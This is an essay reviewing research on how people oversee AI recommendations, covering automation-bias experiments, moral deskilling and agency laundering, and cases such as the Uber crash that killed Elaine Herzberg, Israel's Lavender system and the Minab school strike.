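In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age who had been to university, from a 2022 survey of nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then usually gave its own answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs.

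In the easier rounds, anyone could check the aircraft against a guide. When given AI advice in these rounds, the public switched to a wrong AI answer 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent. These figures include many rounds in which the AI was correct. For the rounds in which it was wrong, the estimates are 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

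Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training may explain the difference, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against the public's 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores. But a person's background in AI did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets. Selection, motivation or military training in general might have protected them instead.

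In about 45 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, the AI was right and participants in both groups kept their own answer. The paper counts this as algorithm aversion, but the totals suggest that the figure includes people who were already right, so it is poor evidence that participants distrusted the AI.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used the full survey of about 9,000 participants to study how reliance on AI varies with a person's knowledge and experience of it. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

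If they are right, a short introductory course could make an office's reviewers rely more on software. But the curve includes every switch, even those from a wrong answer to a right one, so a lower rate of switching doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. The sample also had few experts, as only 25 people answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

### Reviewers with nothing to check

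In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight pictures of places for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

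| Result | In person (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Online participants who heard the robot disagree did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanlike robot and in 65.1 per cent of those with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

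Participants took the task seriously, since they were less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy". The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. That belief was mistaken, but it gave them good reason to change an uncertain answer. The robot had told them it was fallible, but nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right in earlier rounds, so they could not discover that it was guessing.

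Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they did not recruit people with military expertise. The conditions are easier to recognise in a benefits office. Like these participants, a caseworker who sees a score without the evidence behind it, and never hears what happened to the family, can't learn from experience that the system is bad.

### Advice about right and wrong

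Many of an officer's decisions have no answer that can be checked, unlike whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had spent three months working on simulated command tasks with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. Each cadet then chose among five ways of dividing the deaths in an imaginary war between soldiers and civilians. Saving all the civilians would mean six million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers would mean four million.

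The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The proportion was almost the same whether the adviser was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended the option with the fewest civilian deaths. Of the 30 who had changed, 28 changed again, and 16 of them returned to their original choice. About a third of the cadets ended up protecting civilians more than they had at first, and only one ended up protecting them less.

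Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds just because someone asked them again. The human group was also too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two advisers. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff similarly found that advice from AI and from humans had about the same influence on moral choices. But in Wolff's study, advice to follow a moral rule changed people's choices, while advice to save the greater number had little effect.

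Changing one's mind after advice is not a failure of conscience. Aquinas thought people had a duty to inform their conscience, and asking others is one way to do it. Most of the cadets gave moral reasons for their choices, such as the number of deaths or the innocence of civilians. Simply following the adviser was the stated reason in no more than 8 per cent of explanations at either stage. One cadet who disagreed with the robot wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Still, it is worrying that so many reversed themselves twice when the adviser had given them no new facts. They seem to have given most weight to whichever consideration they heard last. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values together, so that an officer doesn't see only the one that supports the recommendation.

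In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (Salatino et al., 2025), military cadets acted as drone operators who decided whether to attack when enemies were present and others might be hurt. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases.

Salatino and colleagues also measured the cadets' sense of agency indirectly and asked them how responsible they felt. The indirect measure rose in the morally difficult cases, but the cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI. It seems people can experience an act as their own and still feel less responsible for it. Since even the conservative AI reduced reported responsibility, an office can't assume that cautious software leaves its staff feeling fully responsible.

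### How many options a reviewer needs

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how software that narrows an overseer's choices affects her sense of responsibility. They analysed the results of 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone online. The drone got into trouble ten times, and each time the screen listed six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI left six, four, two or one of these available and greyed out any others as unsafe. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

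The people with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, and felt that they had understood less and contributed less to causing it. They did not rate the developer's responsibility significantly higher to make up for this. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups with two, four and six options.

Many reviewers have something close to the single option given to some participants in the drone study. A caseworker with "approve" and "reject" buttons sees one proposed action and can refuse it. Participants given a single option refused in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Accepting was reasonable, because the AI was always right until the last round and refusing would not have saved the drone. But a caseworker's refusal can save a family's income, so her choice is more meaningful if she knows enough to use it.

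The result for two options could help designers, but a dishonest employer could also exploit it. If a second option is enough to make staff feel responsible, the employer could add a useless one so that staff blame themselves for outcomes they could not have changed. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Their experiment also showed a trade-off, since only the group with a single option, which left people the least to do, made significantly better decisions.

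### When a reviewer improves the decision

Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent.

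The bird experiment fits a general pattern in their results, in which adding a human to an AI tended to help when the human was the better judge and to do harm when the AI was. This is a problem for the promise of human review, because organisations often buy software for tasks it does better than their staff. But a caseworker who is worse than the software on average can still be better at particular files, such as one with a letter from a women's refuge that the software can't interpret. If the office can send her those files and give her time to read them, she has a good chance of improving on the software.

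Access to independent evidence probably matters most. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and the Allegheny screeners, who were less likely to follow mistaken risk scores, had heard the call and could look up the family's records. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on. Like the cadets, they had committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, so forming a view first is not enough, though it may still help. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment by Buçinca and others on choosing healthy meals, in which designs that made people think harder reduced their reliance on wrong advice. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an office that asks its staff which screen they prefer may well choose a worse one.

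In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that staff be free to overrule the software, and some ask for "meaningful" oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer complaints about the software by pointing to the person who checks it.

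Green's claim about what people can do now looks a little too strong, given the cadets' results and the Allegheny screeners' decisions, but his proposal doesn't depend on it. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. The benefits office could gather this evidence by putting files with known mistakes into the reviewer's queue and counting how many she catches. If she caught only 4 out of 60, the office would have to stop describing her as a safeguard.

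### Whether automation weakens moral judgement

The experiments measure people over minutes or months. The philosopher Shannon Vallor is concerned with what happens over a career. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she warned that technology could cause moral deskilling, the loss of an ability to judge moral cases well because people no longer practise it. The core of her argument can be put like this:

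1. Moral judgement is a skill, which people acquire through practice.
2. Skills fade, or never develop, without practice.
3. Automation takes away opportunities to practise.
4. So automation can leave people worse at moral judgement.

The first premise goes back to Aristotle, who thought that people become just by doing just acts. Someone with sound principles may still need experience to notice that a claimant is too ashamed to mention a violent husband, even if Butler was right to object that any plain, honest man can already tell right from wrong. A harder objection is that practice improves a skill only if people find out when they are wrong. A pilot knows at once when she has landed badly, but a caseworker may misjudge families for twenty years without finding out. Some of the practice that automation removes may therefore only have strengthened the caseworker's prejudices.

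Studies of other kinds of skill provide good evidence for the second premise. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position or recognising a failed instrument.

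These are only analogies for moral judgement. Whether a growth is present is a matter of fact, and doctors look for growths only at work, whereas caseworkers also make moral judgements as parents, friends and citizens. MacIntyre's executives reasoned differently in each role, which suggests that moral judgement practised outside work may not carry over to it.

Whether the third premise holds depends on which decisions the software makes. If it settles the routine claims and leaves the difficult ones to staff, an experienced caseworker gets more practice at moral judgement than before. A new colleague may be worse off, because people usually learn on easy cases, which the software now handles. If staff only approve recommendations, as in the office with 600 a day, both lose practice.

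There is very little direct evidence for the conclusion. A proper test would compare how well caseworkers handle moral cases before and after several years of working with such software, and nobody seems to have done one. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) comes nearest. People who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it, and made similar errors on ambiguous images. But the task was perceptual, and the participants had learned a bad habit rather than lost a skill. Tossell's study of cadets gives slight evidence against the conclusion. After three months with an adviser, the cadets' first answers to the war dilemma resembled those of participants in earlier research, although the adviser had helped them with intelligence and targets rather than moral questions.

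Vallor's argument is therefore plausible but unproven, and it applies most strongly to people who join an office after it has adopted the software. The office could reduce the risk with little effort by having staff decide some of the files without seeing a recommendation. This would keep them in practice and let the office compare their decisions with the software's.

### Exercises for overseers

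Vallor also thought that technology could improve moral skills if it were designed to. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) describes an attempt to train these skills directly. The exercises draw on how early monastic communities made decisions, with members reflecting alone and then listening to one another. Crafa and Scantamburlo ran pilot studies between June and December 2024 with three groups: people at a company, academic researchers and students.

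Each group read about an AI application related to its own work. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone, including which values were at stake, and each chose the risk that seemed most serious and one recommendation for reducing it. They then sat in a circle and read their notes aloud without explaining or defending them, while the others wrote down what they heard as faithfully as they could. Finally, each person read out someone else's recommendation. The worksheets left room for only a few sentences, partly to stop confident speakers from dominating.

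This gives people practice at saying what might be wrong with a system before anyone has told them what to look for, which an approval screen doesn't require. It might also help an engineer find out that her colleagues share a worry she had kept to herself.

But the pilots tested whether the format is workable, and the researchers led the sessions. Participants discussed a described application, so the pilots don't show whether they would catch more wrong decisions when supervising a real one. Crafa and Scantamburlo think the exercises need to become a regular habit to have much effect. An office that adopted them would also have to change the working day, because a caseworker with one minute for each family has no time to use what she has practised.

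## The argument that a human decision-maker hides responsibility

Suppose the reviewer with 600 recommendations a day approves one that stops the payments of a woman in a refuge, and a newspaper finds out. The office replies that a trained caseworker made the decision. Critics of human oversight think that a statement like this can be true and still mislead people about who is responsible. They make at least four different charges:

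- The reviewer takes the blame for the failure of a system over which she had little control. She is then a moral crumple zone.
- The director escapes having to explain his own part in the decision, whoever else gets the blame. This is agency laundering.
- The reviewer feels less responsible because the software seems to have decided. The screen has become a moral buffer.
- The office tells people that there is a "human in the loop" to reassure them, often before anything has gone wrong. This is humanwashing.

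An office could be guilty of all four, but each needs different evidence. Identifying a moral buffer would require studying the reviewer, while identifying agency laundering would require looking at what the director did and how he explained it.

### Operators who take the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) takes her term from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In the accidents she describes, the human operator is blamed, which protects the technology's reputation.

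Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. A pilot then pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, when he should have pointed it down. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistake, but the design of the cockpit made the mistake harder to correct. The two pilots at the controls could not feel what the other was doing. Once the nose was far too high, the computer rejected the angle reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. When a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning came back, as if he had done something wrong. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

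Elish found a similar pattern in the response to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, because their instruments misled them about how much water it had. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed human error. Managers had ignored a recurring blockage and told staff to cut corners when testing valves, but this came out later.

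The operators in both cases made mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out those of designers and managers. American regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, although software now does much of the flying.

The human operator does not always take the blame when an automated system fails. When the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses of radiation, plaintiffs and the press blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, by which time months of inquiry had traced the fault. She expects operators to take the blame mostly in the days after a dramatic accident. That might protect caseworkers, since wrongly stopped benefits tend to come to light slowly. The inquiries into Robodebt reached the heads of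 the department, even though some senior officials tried to blame their junior staff.

### Operators who feel less responsible

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) worried that software can make its users feel less responsible for their decisions. For example, APACHE helps hospitals judge when further treatment would be futile. It was designed only to inform doctors, but if it is nearly always right, an overworked doctor may come to rely on it and tell herself that the computer turned off the life support. Cummings also criticised a military program for planning attacks that used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, because the dog could make users feel more detached from the deaths they were planning.

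She presented these as dangers but did not show that any doctor or planner had felt less responsible. Later experiments partly support her. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash. Participants also held the AI and its developers equally responsible, which suggests that many of them treated the AI as a moral agent.

A moral buffer and a moral crumple zone can affect the same person. A reviewer may feel that the software made the decision and learn only after a scandal that everyone else thinks she made it. She would therefore have had little motive to check the file while she still could.

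### The conditions for agency laundering

Criminals launder money by mixing it with the takings of an honest business, so that nobody asks where it came from. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, argue that people can obscure their responsibility for a decision in a similar way. On their definition, a person launders her agency if:

1. she is morally responsible for some matter;
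2. she ensures that another person, process or thing helps to cause what happens;
3. she presents it, openly or by implication, as having morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability;
4. this obscures how much she herself caused;
5. as a result, she fails to account adequately for events she is responsible for.

The first example involves no software. The chair of a university department controls its curriculum and wants to abolish phlogiston studies, named after a substance chemists once believed in. She could do this alone, but she wants to avoid a quarrel with the colleagues who teach it. So she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows also want to abolish it. Everyone assumes the committee will weigh the evidence fairly. When the phlogiston specialists complain, she answers that the committee decided. They can ask her why she set up a committee, but they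 don't know that she wanted their subject gone, so they don't ask her why.

Suppose that almost everyone in the department opposes phlogiston studies, so any committee would vote the same way. The chair appoints a committee because she believes that departments should govern themselves. She still knows what it will decide, and her influence may be hard to see. But the fifth condition fails, because she only has to account for setting up the committee, and she can do that honestly. The two chairs could appoint the same people and get the same vote. Laundering can therefore be hard to prove from outside, because it may depend on why someone delegated a decision.

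### Teacher scores in Houston and a sentence in Wisconsin

From 2012, the Houston school district used a program called EVAAS to identify teachers to dismiss. EVAAS estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. In the first three years, the district removed between 20 and 25 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective. The company that made EVAAS kept its method secret, so teachers could not check their scores. The district also refused to correct mistakes in individual scores, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed other teachers' scores. In 2017, a federal judge accepted that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right.

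Rubel and colleagues think the district met all five conditions. It was responsible for hiring and firing, it gave EVAAS a part in those decisions, and it defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But pupils' progress depends on much besides their teacher. The American Statistical Association had warned in 2014 that most studies found teachers had only a small effect on pupils' test scores. By praising EVAAS as a measure of progress, the district drew attention away from its own choice to use it to judge teachers. Teachers heard that they had lost their jobs for being ineffective, but EVAAS scores could not show that they were.

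Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to charges connected with a drive-by shooting. A program called COMPAS, whose method was secret, rated him likely to reoffend, including violently. The judge mentioned the rating and gave him a sentence in the maximum range. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had also given independent reasons, such as Loomis's conduct under earlier supervision. The court also ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports containing them must carry warnings.

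Rubel and colleagues conclude that this was not agency laundering, because the ruling leaves the judge to account for the sentence. They admit that the judge may have followed the score and thought of his other reasons afterwards. If so, his explanation would have hidden how much the software influenced him. So the ruling makes it harder for a judge to cite the program as an excuse, but it can't ensure that the reasons he gives are the ones he acted on. On their account, even a judge who had thought carefully would be laundering his agency if he wrote only that he agreed with COMPAS.

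### Laundering through a human reviewer

In these cases people might hide behind a program. The definition also covers someone who hides behind a person, as the chair hid behind her committee. Here is how the director of the benefits office could do it:

1. He is responsible for how the office stops people's payments.
2. He arranges that no payment stops until the reviewer clicks "approve".
3. He tells the public that an experienced caseworker considers every case.
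4. People conclude that she makes the decisions, and overlook that he bought the software, set its threshold and gave her 600 cases a day.
5. When a family complains, he says that he can't interfere with a caseworker's judgement, and he never explains his own choices.

This meets every condition. Like the first chair, the director can predict the verdict, because he knows the reviewer has time to check only 40 files and will approve the other 560. He has laundered his agency, and he has also made the reviewer a crumple zone, because she may lose her job if she is blamed, whereas a program would lose nothing.

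He could avoid the charge by publicly admitting that the reviewer checks 40 files a day and that the software in effect decides the rest. The third and fourth conditions would then fail. The office would no longer be laundering responsibility, but it would still be stopping the payments of dozens of innocent families a day.

The definition doesn't require the director to intend any of this. When journalists found that Facebook's software let advertisers target people in a category called "Jew hater", the company said it had never intended or anticipated this. Rubel and colleagues believed the company but still thought it had laundered its agency, because it owed an explanation of why it had built a system that ran with so little supervision. On this view, a director who sincerely believes in his reviewer can also be guilty of laundering. That stretches the word, which suggests deceit. Before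 calling him dishonest, it seems fairer to ask whether he had done the arithmetic, though he would have no excuse for repeating his claim once someone had shown it to him.

His statement to the public would also be an example of what Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) describe in *Humanwashing* and compare to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green they are. They argue that even the word "loop" misleads. Someone operating a robot from a distance is in a loop, because they receive information from its sensors and send instructions back, but a reviewer who approves decisions about benefits may never hear what came of them. In ordinary speech, keeping someone "in the loop" means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to do anything.

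The law can reward organisations for saying that a human is involved. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations could use such a claim to avoid it, though this became harder after the SCHUFA ruling. A proposed European law on liability for AI, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. Their case rests on argument, and they don't measure how often organisations make empty claims of human involvement.

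### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

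The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the crash in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). With some details from press reports, the last seconds went like this:

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The software detected Herzberg. It never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article, explains that it started tracking her afresh each time it changed its mind about what she was.
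- **1.2 seconds:** The software recognised an emergency, according to Smart Cities Dive. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when it could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the driver to step in.
- **About 1 second:** Vasquez looked up at the road.
- **About 0.2 seconds:** The car alerted her that it was slowing down.
- **0.02 seconds:** She began to steer. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour.

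Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB also listed contributing failings at Uber. The company had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively, and switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. It had also done too little about automation complacency, and the NTSB considered Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of that complacency. Fortune adds that Uber's testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, and that less than five months before the crash it had gone from two safety drivers per car to one. The NTSB also mentioned Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired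 by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests.

Vasquez is the only person convicted over the death. A county prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber, which had quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports.

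Elish wrote about the crash before the NTSB had finished its investigation. She noted how quickly attention moved to Vasquez, and quoted Tempe's police chief as saying that Uber would probably not be at fault. But Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone, because watching the road was her whole job and nobody had made it impossible. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. That is a good question about the last second, but the software had detected Herzberg more than four seconds earlier.

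It was fair to hold Vasquez responsible if, as Thompson argues, nobody becomes less blameworthy because others are also to blame. It is harder to accept that nobody else was held criminally responsible. Someone at Uber decided to remove the second driver, even though people had known for decades that drivers and pilots stop paying attention when a machine does nearly everything.

Uber is not a clear case of agency laundering, because it told investigators about its software and the changes it had made, and the findings are public. An operator can therefore be the only person convicted even when her employer's failings are publicly known.

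### Whom people blame in experiments

In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, people judged hypothetical crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one. When both did, people blamed the human more. This fits Elish's prediction and the case of Vasquez, in which the car and the driver both failed.

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) compares oversight arrangements. It is only an anonymised conference abstract, so its results should be treated with caution until a full paper appears. In its first experiment, 260 people read about a hospital's AI triage system that gave a patient too low a priority, and the patient died. Depending on the version, a nurse was in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. Participants rated the responsibility of the nurse, the AI, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital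 board that commissioned it.

People gave very similar ratings whether the nurse had to approve each decision or only had to step in when necessary. Removing her from the decision process changed her rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large difference. The ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed, by more than 0.73 standard deviations, while the AI's rating hardly changed. The abstract's emphasis on the "perceived importance of operational proximity" suggests that people blamed the nurse more when she was close to the decision.

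The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. Participants put more of the blame on the IT staff and the board when the design was at fault, but their ratings of the nurse did not detectably change. The abstract calls the effects on the IT staff and the board "pronounced", though they account for only about 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in ratings.

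If the results hold up, telling the public about a bad design may increase the blame on managers without reducing the blame on the operator. Moving a reviewer from approving decisions to monitoring them also would not protect her, since people seem to hold her about equally responsible either way. But the participants judged a short story about strangers, while a court would hear how many patients the nurse had to watch and what her employer had told her about the system.

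### In defence of the human approver

Defenders of human oversight can reply that laundering responsibility is an abuse of oversight, as laundering money is an abuse of banking. The second department chair delegated honestly, and the Wisconsin court allowed judges to see a risk score while keeping them responsible for the sentence. This reply refutes the claim that human approval always hides responsibility. It is weaker against Green's complaint that governments require oversight without evidence that people can do it, since a director could then mislead the public while following the rules in good faith.

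A named approver can also make responsibility clearer. Without one, a family may have to deal with a supplier, an IT department and a committee, each of which refers them to another. The approver may also work better if she knows she will have to explain herself. Cummings describes an experiment from 2000 by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, in which people who had to justify their performance on a simulated flight made fewer errors of omission and commission and did better overall. Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people feel less responsible in a group.

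However, those participants could do better, for example by checking gauges. A reviewer with one minute per family can't become more careful just because her name is on the letter. She might approve fewer recommendations to protect herself, or spend her minute defending her decision in writing. Naming the approver makes responsibility clearer only if the office also names the people who chose the software, the threshold and the workload.

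The last reply is that people would find it even harder to challenge a decision if no human made it. A post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2023) gives the example of someone refused a loan. If a financial adviser refuses it, the applicant can ask for her reasons, tell her they are biased, and complain to her supervisor or a regulator. If a computer refuses it, the applicant may have no idea how the decision was made and nobody to ask.

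This is a strong reason to keep people in such offices, but it assumes that the adviser has reasons to give. If the woman in the refuge telephones the reviewer who approved the software's recommendation without reading her file, the reviewer can honestly say only that the software recommended it. Still, the reviewer can now open the file, see the letter from the refuge and restore the payments, if the office has given her the power to do so. She may help that family more after the decision than before it. An office with too few staff to check every recommendation could at least make sure that someone with that power answers the telephone.

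## Officers who approve targets proposed by software

Unlike a caseworker who stops the wrong family's payments, an officer who approves a strike on the wrong building can't reverse the mistake, so any check has to come before the launch. Several armies now use software to find and rank targets, and they say that people still decide what to attack. The New Indian Express reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said this about the 2026 war with Iran.

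### Where people judge in a targeting process

Soldiers call the steps from information to a strike the "kill chain". For a building that planners choose in advance, The New Indian Express and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describe American practice roughly like this:

1. Intelligence analysts study satellite images and other evidence, and record in a database what the building is.
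2. The regional command adds it to a target list, which military lawyers examine.
3. As an operation approaches, planners use software to bring the information together, rank the targets and match them with weapons.
4. In the last day or two, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of old and new images.
5. A commander authorises the strike.
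6. A crew launches the weapon.

Most of these steps involve a human judgement, each on a different question. The analyst decides what the building is, the lawyer decides whether the law allows an attack on such a building, and the commander decides whether the attack is worth the deaths it may cause. The lawyer and the commander both depend on the analyst's record, so if it describes a school as a barracks, they can think carefully and still approve an attack on children.

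American planners do much of this work in the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that trained software to recognise people and vehicles in drone footage. Google left the program in 2018 after protests by its staff. Albergotti writes that officers can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. According to Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

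### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender rated how likely each resident of Gaza was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

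One officer claimed to have spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and to have added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The sources said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and then let officers adopt its list. Two of them said that in the early weeks the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. For a strike on a senior commander, it sometimes accepted more than 100.

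The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assesses the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a database that cross-references sources can also produce a ranking, and officers can neglect an examination that the rules require. The remaining dispute is about what officers did with each name, and nobody outside the army can settle it without the army's records. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, accept that Israeli operators could formally veto every target, but think that the army organised the work in a way that made real control unlikely.

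If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake, and one person could have approved the whole list in a little over 200 hours. Confirming that a target was a man would have caught the women but missed civil defence workers whose communication patterns resembled a militant's, which was one of the mistakes the sources described.

The reported limits on civilian deaths took away a different judgement. The law of war requires a commander to weigh the civilian deaths he expects from an attack against its military value, but an officer working to a limit of 20 only has to check that the expected deaths don't exceed it. According to the officers, someone senior had already made the moral decision, and they applied it to people they knew almost nothing about. A fixed limit need not be cruel, and a limit of zero for junior militants would have protected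 many families.

One officer told Abraham that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a reasonable argument for using software. The officer added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is close to Cummings's warning that software could make its users feel less responsible.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up sometime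 between 2013 and 2016.

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Officials familiar with the inquiry described it to Bloomberg, and The New Indian Express and Hindustan Times relay what they said:

- The main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
- An intelligence analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to that database.
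- After diplomatic talks collapsed, staff had a matter of days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets.
- Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had gone from ten people working to prevent civilian harm to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.
- Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

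The officials also said that confidence in the military classification remained high at every stage of review. This is less reassuring if the reviewers were all reading the same record, and each approval may have given the next person another reason to trust it.

Albergotti had reported in March that humans, not AI, were to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. They said that the analysts who build target lists over many years had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. A closer look at satellite images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike. Albergotti concluded that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake.

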